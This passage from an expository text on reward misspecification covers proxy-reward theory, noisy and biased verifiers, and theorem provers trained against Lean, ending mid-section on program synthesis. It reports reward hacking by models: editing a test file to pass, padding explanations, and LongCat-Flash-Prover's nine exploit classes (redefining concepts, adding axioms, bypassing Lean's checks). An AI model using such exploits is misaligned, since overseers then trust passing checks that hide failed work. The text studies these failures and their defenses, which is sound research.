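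Imagine an agent that divides its time between task A, task B and idling. The true reward is 2 per unit of time on A and 3 on B, the proxy swaps these two numbers, and idling earns nothing. An agent that starts with a third of its time on each activity scores 1.67 on both rewards. The steepest way to increase the proxy is to move time from idling to the two tasks, with most of it going to A, until the agent spends 60% of its time on A and 40% on B. The proxy is now 2.6 and the true reward 2.4. No idle time is left, so the agent can only raise the proxy further by moving time from B to A. At 100% A the proxy reaches 3, and the true reward has fallen to 2.

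In general, if the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90° and training starts inside the solid, both scores rise at first. When training reaches a face, it has to change direction, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. The proxy's gain per unit of distance also shrinks with every turn, so the risk of reducing the true reward grows as optimization continues.

This leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the rewards is at most $\theta$. They should stop as soon as

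$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1})-\tilde J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert\tilde R\rVert .$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the list of visit counts for policy $\pi_i$, and $\lVert\tilde R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy reward vector, ignoring directions in which policies cannot vary. In the example, the angle is about 38° and the right-hand side is 1.34. The proxy reward rises by 2.16 per unit of distance until the path reaches the edge of the triangle, then by only 0.71 along the edge. Since 0.71 is below 1.34, the rule stops training at the edge, where the agent spends 60% of its time on A. The true reward there is 2.4, the highest on the path, but an agent that spent all its time on B would earn 3.

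The rule guards against a drop for every true reward within the angle, so it can stop earlier than necessary. If the true reward were identical to the proxy, the rule would still have stopped at 2.6 when 3 was available. Karwowski and colleagues tested it with randomly generated rewards on grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments. Ordinary optimization produced a drop in true reward in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The guarantee also fails if a designer overestimates the proxy's accuracy and sets $\theta$ too small.

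### Correlation under optimization

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more forgiving definition, which starts from a base policy such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. The optimized policy made its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved quickly while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

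They prove a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy $\pi_0$, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy ($\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$):

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is one less than the average ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, where the average is over actions sampled from the new policy.

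The bound gives a rough idea of how accurate a proxy needs to be, which depends on how hard training optimizes it. Take a language model that writes one response to each prompt, with proxy scores that follow a bell curve. Training that keeps only the best-scoring half of the responses doubles the frequency of each response it keeps, so $\chi^2=1$, and the proxy rises by 0.80 standard deviations. If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is $r=0.9$, the true reward must rise by at least 0.40. Keeping only the top 1% raises the proxy by 2.67, but $\chi^2$ is now 99 and the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees any gain in the true reward. With a correlation of 0.99, the guaranteed gain is 1.27. At the top 0.1%, even a correlation of 0.99 is too low to guarantee a gain.

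Their remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy during training. In a simulator of insulin treatment, the base policy's true score was −72.6 (in thousands). Optimizing the proxy alone reduced it to −599.0, optimizing with the penalty raised it to −47.6, and training on the true reward reached −43.4. The usual penalty for language models, which limits changes in the probability of each action, did not improve on the base policy in this simulator. Slightly smaller doses of insulin lead to very different glucose levels over time.

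The penalty was less successful in a pandemic simulator, where it raised the true score from −12.26 to −10.68 at best, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. The main limitation for maximizing a formal objective is that the penalty is largest for outputs the base policy almost never produces, and the best outputs may be among them.

### An experiment with an exactly computable reward

A researcher usually cannot compute the true reward of every output during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) built a task where this is possible. The rules of an access policy allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the request contains personal data. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

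The language model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes a short explanation. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values fixes the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if no feature can be left out. A program extracts the features that the explanation cites and computes two numbers. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall $R$ is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true reward is

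$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

with small deductions for excessive length or a wrong statement of the decision. An explanation that cites exactly one minimal reason scores 1, so the maximum is known.

The experimenters made seven kinds of degraded verifier, each by changing one part of this calculation. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations that differ in true quality. A tied score counts as half an error. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). Neither measurement requires a trained model.

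They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against each verifier. Each step sampled eight explanations of one decision and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. After initial fine-tuning on examples, the model's true score was 0.731 on 96 cases from four access policies that it never trained on. The table gives the true score on the same cases after the 150 steps, with two values where they used two random seeds.

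| Verifier | What it does | Selection error | Bias | Steps with no signal | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Computes the true reward | 0 | none | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | pessimistic | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to extract the cited features | 0.090 | pessimistic | 26 | 0.865 |
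| Coarse categories | Treats related features as the same | 0.036 | optimistic | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% noise | Randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited | 0.080 | pessimistic | 0 | 0.821 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | optimistic | 137 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.193 | optimistic | 75 | 0.692 |
| 15% noise | As above | 0.192 | pessimistic | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
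| Sufficiency | Scores how far the cited features fix the decision | 0.209 | optimistic | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| 30% noise | As above | 0.351 | pessimistic | 0 | 0.641 |

Training with the exact reward improved the model substantially, but its average explanation still scored 0.095 to 0.162 below the maximum. This gap remained even though the reward encoded the objective perfectly, at least relative to the program that extracts the features.

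The sufficiency verifier shows how hacking works. One explanation late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8, or 0.375, and its recall was 1 because it included all three relevant features, so its true score was $2\times0.375\times1/1.375$, or about 0.55. Its verifier score was 1, because fixing all eight features fixes the decision if fixing three of them is enough. Citing just those three would also have scored 1. Extra features don't lower the verifier's score, and they help whenever the model might otherwise omit a relevant one. By the end of the first run, the verifier's average score on the held-out cases was 0.940, while the true average had fallen to 0.667.

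The outcome-only verifier failed differently. The model already stated the decision correctly, so all eight explanations usually scored 1. In 137 of the 150 steps, no explanation scored above the group's average, so there was nothing to reinforce.

Some verifiers were wrong about many individual scores but did little harm. Removing one important rule from a fixed access policy used in the audit changed about 10% of decisions, but the selection error was only 0.042. Training depends mostly on which explanations in a group score higher, and the outdated rules mostly preserved that order. The language-model judge was similar. The experimenters informally expected the model to hack it, based on the judge's scores at the start of training, but the judge's low selection error correctly predicted the harmless result.

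They summarized the 13 runs with degraded verifiers in a formula. The loss of true score, compared with exact training, was roughly $\beta su$, where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps with a training signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. This may be because an optimistic verifier rewards a specific bad behaviour that the model can learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples. They fitted the formula after the runs, and it predicts less than half of the loss for the outcome-only verifier.

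The sizes of these effects did not replicate. The same researchers repeated the experiment with different training software and a second model. Training on the sufficiency verifier again gave a lower true score than exact training in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. The optimistic constant fell to 0.565 and the other to 0.175, so the optimistic one was still larger. Differences in the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision of the weights and the length of training did not explain why the effects were smaller. A model of 8 billion parameters did not fit in memory, so the results don't show how the effects change with model size.

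Training on nine real access policies was inconclusive because the task was too easy, and even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of the 150 steps. In a separate test of the original models on real policies, the model that had learned to pad its explanations with extra features got the highest average $F_1$, 0.779 compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward, although the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Its recall was so high that the padding did not lower its score much. So $F_1$ is a debatable measure of a good explanation, even when a program computes it exactly.

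### Random noise and consistent mistakes

Other researchers have found that models can learn well from quite unreliable verifiers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the verifier. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for a whole group of sampled programs with probability $p$. The model trained on clean results scored 0.890. With $p$ up to 20%, the score fell by an average of less than 1 percentage point, and at 30% it fell by about 2 points. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the interval at 20% runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the score fell substantially.

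Reversing a whole group's results also reverses the direction of its update. If 20% of groups are reversed, eight updates in ten point the right way and two point the wrong way, so the net update is 0.6 times the clean one, or $1-2p$ times for a fraction $p$ of groups. Errors that hit programs independently within a group did somewhat more damage, because they can scramble the ranking instead of reversing it. At $p=10\%$, runs with independent errors ended at 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole-group reversals.

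Skalse and colleagues' definition helps explain why purely random errors can be tolerable. Suppose a verifier rejects correct answers with probability $a$ and accepts wrong ones with probability $b$, regardless of anything else about the answer. If a policy is correct with probability $q$, its expected score is

$$b+(1-a-b)\,q .$$

If $a+b<1$, this increases with $q$, so the noisy reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does and has the same optimum. The noise still weakens the signal and slows learning.

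A consistent error in the reward does change the final result. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add several decimal numbers and deliberately built specific errors into the verifier. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. Random errors delayed this rise without much effect on final accuracy. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, because the models learned to include the word and nearly every answer then passed. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models learned to write Python-like code and invent its output. In one example, the correct answer was 79.637 and the invented output was −33.054.

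The two words accompany different behaviour. Egashira and colleagues measure this by taking all answers that contain a phrase and averaging how much better each one is than its group by the true reward. They trained models with many three-token phrases as the blind spot. If a phrase was common at the start and its average was negative, accuracy collapsed. If it was common and its average was positive, accuracy plateaued. Rare phrases with a negative average tended to disappear during training and did no harm.

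The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. When one verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low, accuracy plateaued. Accepting errors in just one direction halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the outcome was worse because training then pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

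Consistently rejecting correct answers was much less harmful. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected everything written in English, so at first it rejected almost every correct answer. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive words that got past the language detector. Both then learned to do the sums. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, a policy that always passes is always right. Such a policy exists as long as the verifier accepts at least one correct answer to every question, though training may take a long time to find it. This guarantee fails when the verifier accepts wrong answers, so the most important loopholes in proof checkers and program tests are those that let bad outputs through.

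The studies are therefore compatible. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they state that this does not model persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a small language model that guessed the test results, the programmer's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores from the small model rose. With a larger model in that role, the programmer's final true score was 0.869.

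The percentages also measure different things. In the access-policy experiment, the 15% noise rate applied separately to each of ten features, so about 80% of explanations had at least one error. The noise also came before the $F_1$ calculation, so it does more than rescale the reward.

Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct verifier in every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus. In the "python" case, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a correct verifier in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

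### Adding human examples

*Countdown-Code* (2026) makes a loophole easy to study by letting the model edit the test that checks its solution. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. The model works with two files, one for its solution and one for the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression is correct. The model is hacking when it earns the proxy reward without the true reward, for instance by rewriting the test to accept anything.

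Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used this task to test a method that adds demonstrations to the reward. Alongside the policy, they train a discriminator, a second model that estimates the probability $D$ that an output came from the demonstrations rather than the policy. The policy's reward is $D$ if the output passes the verifier and 0 otherwise. With this method, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with minimal hacking, while ordinary training on the flawed verifier collapsed into hacking.

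In principle, the method can tolerate some hacks among the demonstrations. An ideal discriminator sets $D$ to $\rho/(\rho+\pi)$, where $\rho$ is how often a kind of output occurs in the demonstrations and $\pi$ is how often the policy produces it. Suppose hacks make up 10% of the demonstrations and 90% of the policy's passing outputs. A hack then earns 0.1/(0.1+0.9), or 0.1, and an honest solution earns 0.9, so training moves away from hacking. Honest solutions lose this advantage once the policy hacks as often as the demonstrations do, because both kinds of output then earn 0.5.

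For a formal objective, the demonstrations add a second proxy, similarity to the examples. An unusual proof or arrangement of points can be better than any of the examples, but the discriminator would give it a lower score for being unusual. In *Countdown-Code*, stopping the model from editing the test would be a more direct fix.

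## Do theorem provers trained against a proof checker prove what they are asked to prove?

Proof checkers exist to prevent the most harmful kind of verifier error, which is accepting a bad output. Many AI provers train against a checker called Lean. Some have earned rewards without proving the intended theorem, usually because of faults in the software around the checker or in the statement people gave it, rather than in the proof checking itself.

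### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (a piece of code) of that type. For example, the statement "if a whole number $n$ is even, then $n^2$ is even" is a type whose terms are functions. Such a function takes a number $n$ and evidence that $n$ is even, meaning a number $k$ such that $n=2k$, and returns evidence that $n^2$ is even. Since $n^2=4k^2=2(2k^2)$, it can return $2k^2$ with a proof of this equation. The false statement "the square of every whole number is even" is also a type, but it has no terms, because no function can return evidence that $1^2$ is even.

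Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the right type, which a small program called the kernel does. People and AI systems usually write tactics, which are commands such as "split into cases" or "simplify", and a much larger part of Lean turns these into a term. Mistakes in that larger part do no harm as long as the kernel checks the final term. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), points out that users don't have to trust the kernel either, because they can export a proof and run it through checkers that other people wrote in other programming languages.

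### Training against the checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the historical model for this kind of training. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is one of many provers that learned from a reward of 1 or 0 from Lean, according to Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*. A typical round of training has four steps:

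1. The training program picks a formal statement and samples several proofs from the model.
2. Lean compiles each proof.
3. Each proof earns 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise.
4. The program changes the model's parameters to make the accepted proofs more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give a common rule for the last step. Each proof gets a weight, called its advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

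$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)} .$$

If two of eight proofs pass, those two get an advantage of 1.73 each and the others get −0.58 each. If all eight fail, there is nothing to reinforce, so a prover learns nothing from theorems far beyond its ability.

Kim and Yun tried to help provers learn more from failed proofs. Lean reports where the first error occurs, so they scored the tactics before it separately from the rest. Further training with this reward raised one prover's success rate from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F, a benchmark of Olympiad-style problems, with 64 attempts per problem. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises, the rate barely changed (19.1% before and 19.0% after). The credit for tactics before the error is a proxy, since a tactic can be valid without helping to finish the proof.

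Training a theorem prover with a reward of 1 for each proof the checker accepts and 0 otherwise is close to the best case for a precise objective. Proofs have a maximum length, so the impossibility results for open-ended tasks do not apply. If the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof, and it receives the right statement, then the only possible error in the reward is a 0 for a correct proof. Kim and Yun, for example, gave Lean 15 seconds per proof, so a correct proof that took longer earned 0.

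Even a badly translated statement can be useful for training, because a prover can still try to prove or refute it. AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematics. For the Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand.

Provers have improved quickly since then. PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for North American undergraduates. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a leading open prover of 2025, solved 7.1% of them with 1,024 attempts per problem. By March 2026, the open prover LongCat-Flash-Prover had solved 41.5% with 118 attempts per problem, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 87.9% with an undisclosed number. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard now uses harder problems, and Axiom Math's Axiom Prover leads it with 264 solved. General-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic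 have proved famous open conjectures.

### What the kernel leaves unchecked

If the kernel is sound and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists what can still go wrong. The original problem may be wrong, or the formal statement may not express it. The surrounding software may also accept a proof that the kernel never checked or that relies on an extra axiom.

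These gaps allow two kinds of failure. In a false acceptance, the software rewards a file that does not prove the formal statement it was meant to prove. If $U$ is "prove this formal statement", the verifier fails to encode $U$. In a mistranslation, the file proves the formal statement, but the statement differs from the problem people had in mind. The prover has then done what the specification required, like the planner's system that placed the fire stations at the corners of the town. A better checker can prevent a false acceptance, but catching a mistranslation requires someone to compare the statement with the problem.

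### Editing the text around the theorem

The clearest case of false acceptance in training comes from LongCat-Flash-Prover, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese technology company Meituan. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of sampled proofs that passed surged around the 80th step of reinforcement learning. The researchers were suspicious and looked for the cause.

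The reward came from an existing open-source pipeline with two tests. Lean had to compile the file without errors, and the target theorem had to match the original. The model could edit everything else in the file. Legitimate proofs need some of this freedom because they often add helper lemmas. But the rest of the file also determines what the words in the theorem mean. If the model redefines "prime" there, a theorem about primes can become trivial without any change to its wording.

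The researchers found nine classes of exploit. Four change what the file proves by replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, redefining background concepts, altering definitions specific to the problem, or changing how a standard symbol behaves. Two add assumptions, either as axioms or as variables shared by the whole file. The other three interfere with checking by ending compilation early, modifying Lean's syntax, or bypassing its safety checks.

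To repair the reward, the researchers wrote a parser that breaks the original problem and the submitted file into components and compares them. They resumed training from step 80 with this stricter check. Then they sampled proofs for 1,024 training problems from both versions of the model and applied the checks one after another.

| Proofs that pass | Exploiting model (step 100) | Repaired model (step 96) |
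|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| and comparison of the theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| and the strict check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Comparing the theorem with the original caught only 4 of the exploiting model's fakes, while the strict check caught another 713. The model also produced fewer valid proofs than the repaired version, 286 against 499. This is reward hacking in the full sense, because the verifier's score rose while the true score was lower than it would have been with the right reward.

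The training rule is enough to explain this. Once a few sampled files pass the checker because of a trick, the next update makes similar files more likely, just as it would if they contained genuine proofs.

The repair reduced the exploits but did not eliminate them. After 16 more steps, 203 of the repaired model's 702 apparently successful proofs still failed the strict check. Some of these may be honest proofs that used a forbidden feature, because the check compares code and does not test whether a change matters. The check also targets only the nine patterns that the researchers had already seen, so it could miss others.

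### Theorems that never reached the kernel

Other false acceptances came from bugs in Lean itself. In versions before 4.20.0, a command that searches Lean's library could leave a gap in a proof. Under certain conditions, Lean then dropped the theorem without reporting an error or sending it to the kernel, so this was not a kernel error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, the latter two from the 7-billion-parameter version.

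DeepSeek's researchers reported the problem, but the model still produces such proofs. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter version on PutnamBench without further training and examined every proof that compiled. Lean uses the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, and most pipelines search the text for it. The faulty proofs passed that search because they didn't contain the word, but they still depended on the axiom behind it. With 32 attempts per problem, Vamshi and Yang removed 4 proofs found by plain sampling and 11 found by tree search. With 128 attempts, they removed 8 and 19, respectively. They do not attribute the higher counts for tree search to the method itself.

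False acceptances are more serious when a prover makes repeated attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 220 attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success, so even an unreliable prover is quite useful with an exact checker. But if one attempt in a thousand triggers a bug in the checker, 220 attempts will produce at least one fake proof for about 20% of statements, including false ones.

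The simplest remedy is to use Lean to list the axioms a proof depends on, and to reject the proof if any are not among the standard three. This also excludes proofs that use a compiled program to settle a claim. That shortcut requires users to trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of "false", from which anything follows.

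A stronger remedy is a tool called comparator, which checks that the submitted code proves the statement in a separate challenge file, using only permitted axioms. The prover cannot edit the challenge file, which removes the freedom that most of LongCat-Flash-Prover's exploits relied on. Lean's leaderboard uses comparator to verify solutions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution that comparator doesn't solve every problem, and give the search-command bug as an example.

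The most thorough option is to export the finished proof and check it with several independent kernels, because Lean can still have bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits described one in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The bug made a bogus proof a few lines long appear as checked, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A later version fixed it.

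### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

None of these remedies helps if the formal statement mistranslates the problem. In a simple example from Lin and colleagues, several children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The program that translated this problem into Lean left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12. Lean therefore accepts a proof that the answer is 6 as well as a proof that it is 3.

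Leaving out a condition usually makes a problem easier, but other mistakes make it impossible. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. One problem in a benchmark called FormalMath concerns the numbers $a^2+1$ and the numbers $b^2-4b+5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers. The first set is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and the second contains all of these and also 1, so the first is contained in the second. In the Lean version, $b^2-4b$ becomes 0 whenever it should be negative. The second set then starts at 5 and is contained in the first. The theorem is false because the second set no longer contains 2.

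A statement can also become trivial because its assumptions contradict each other. A problem in an early version of CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, concerned a repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is $N$. The translation said that no number smaller than $N$ is a period. That includes 0, but shifting a sequence by 0 places always leaves it unchanged, so no sequence satisfies the assumption. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics. (The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected this.)

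To find out how common such defects are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five popular benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the denominator isn't zero, and many are harmless. For 398 findings, the checks produced machine-checkable evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem. Half of these 398 were in one benchmark, ProverBench, and involved axioms in the problem files, which a prover might be able to cite instead of proving anything. The totals also count a problem more than once if it appears in several versions, so they do not give an error rate for the field.

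Defects can raise or lower a prover's score. The auditors corrected by hand 20 problems with proven defects, all impossible as stated. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. On ProofNet, where many translations were too weak, scores were lower on the corrected benchmark. An overall score can therefore look about right because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

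Language models can help find mistranslations, but not reliably. In a test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. LongCat-Flash-Prover's training used the votes of two language models to decide whether a translation was faithful. Its researchers also replaced benchmark statements they judged faulty with ones their own model had written, which makes its scores harder to compare with those of other provers.

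Lin and colleagues use proofs to detect some mistranslations. If a problem has only one answer and a prover can prove two different ones, the translation must be wrong. Their method flagged at least 6.1% of the statements from three open translation models and 1.8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. The true error rates may be higher, because the method misses a mistranslation if it still allows only one answer or if the prover fails to prove a second one.

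Mistranslations have also made research problems appear solved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Who checked the statements behind the famous proofs of 2026?

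Despite these problems, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of several famous results in 2026. The proofs are far too long for anyone to read, so readers mainly need to check whether the formal theorem states the famous result. This is much harder for some results than for others.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n+y^n=z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. It is the easiest case because anyone can compare that statement with a line of Lean. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, and Anthropic's Claude agents turned it into 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, compiled the code himself.

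The Riemann hypothesis is harder to state, because it involves the zeta function $\zeta$, which needs its own definition. It asserts that

$$\zeta(s)=0\ \text{ and }\ s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\ \Rightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The statement it proves was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement in a journal more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof.

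A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result, using four questions that Buzzard had published the previous week:

- Is the formal statement correct? Experts in number theory and Lean had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools, one of them comparator, confirmed that the theorems matched.
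- Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel and several independent ones accepted the exported proof. For two of these checkers, there is also a formal proof of soundness, which takes set theory for granted.

The checkers read an exported file containing only the proof, so malicious code in the original could not affect them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the proof used only the three standard axioms and all 175,187 modules compiled under Lean 4.33.1. The Trail of Bits bug affected that version, so successful compilation alone would have been weaker evidence than the independent kernels' checks.

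The other results depended more on AI systems to check the statement. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. It implies that some polynomials with a short description have no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. To confirm that the Lean theorem states this result, a reader must check the definitions of an arithmetic circuit and of both classes of polynomials. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's release had about 73,000 lines of Lean and that no human mathematician had checked it yet. But *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) notes that OpenAI's proof also came with a formal version and differed from Anthropic's at key steps. Two separate formalizations with the same conclusion make a mistake in the definitions less likely to matter.

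The exact wording of a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow matters a great deal. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that the flow can reach infinite speed in finite time under a smooth outside force. The agents took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalize it in Lean, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that this can happen without an outside force. Lean can verify both theorems, but a reader has to know which one a file contains.

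A mismatch of this kind occurred with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in October that their models had disproved it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's machine-checked theorem was weaker than the one it announced. The kernel's guarantee therefore covers only the weaker theorem. Anthropic states in its paper that AI models, "not a mechanical check", compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Neither fact means the announced result is false.

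Companies can make the comparison easier. When OpenAI released ten other mathematical results, it listed the twelve main theorems with their Lean names, the files that contain them and the axioms they use. A mathematician checking the translation then has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out. OpenAI labelled the review status "agent-reviewed".

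### What an accepted proof guarantees

If people have fixed a statement and understood it, and a sound kernel has accepted a proof of exactly that statement from the standard axioms, then the output fully satisfies the objective. This holds whether the prover reasoned its way to the proof, copied it or found it by chance after a thousand failures. Few other objectives allow such a strong guarantee about a single output, though program verification comes closest.

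The guarantee does not mean that a prover will succeed on the next theorem, and failure does not show that the theorem is false or even especially hard. At its best published score, LongCat-Flash-Prover left 58.5% of PutnamBench unsolved.

It also leaves open why the prover writes what it writes. During LongCat-Flash-Prover's training, the model produced outputs that earned the reward without proving the theorem. This is good evidence that training on accepted proofs had not produced a system that reliably tried to prove the theorem it was given. It is weaker evidence that the model was trying to earn the reward instead, because a habit of writing certain kinds of code would have produced the same results. An exact verifier accepts the same proofs whether a model is trying to prove the theorem or to earn the reward, so a perfect training record cannot distinguish the two either.

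Finally, mathematicians want more from a proof than acceptance by a kernel. Two days after the Riemann proof was released, Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that nobody had yet understood it. A reward of 1 for any accepted proof does not favor a short, illuminating argument over one with 17 million lines.

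## Does program search meet the specification or only pass the check?

Program synthesis automatically produces a program from a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. The specification is the objective $U$, and it usually covers infinitely many inputs. A proof can settle whether a program meets it, as Lean proofs do for theorems. Most code generation relies on checks that take less work than a proof but that a wrong program is more likely to pass.

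### Three ways to check a sorting program

Suppose the specification is that a program must sort any list of whole numbers. The most common check is a set of tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. If the tests are [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4], a program can pass by storing those two answers, even if it returns nonsense for every other list. More tests make this harder, but they still cover only a sample of the possible lists.

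A proof covers every input, but it establishes only the property someone wrote down. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. If the output must also be as long as the input, a list of zeros of that length satisfies the specification. If it must also contain the same set of values, the program can turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2, 2]. To rule this out, the specification has to require that each value occur exactly as often in the output as in the input, which leaves only one allowed output for each input.

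A check can return a score instead of a pass or fail, such as the share of neighbouring pairs in the right order. This helps a search, because a program that makes one mistake scores higher than one that makes ten. But a program that returns a list of zeros still gets the maximum score.

The program that stores two answers violates the specification even though it passes the check. The program that returns the empty list meets its specification, so whoever wrote that specification made the mistake.

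### Searching with counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis combines tests with a check on all inputs:

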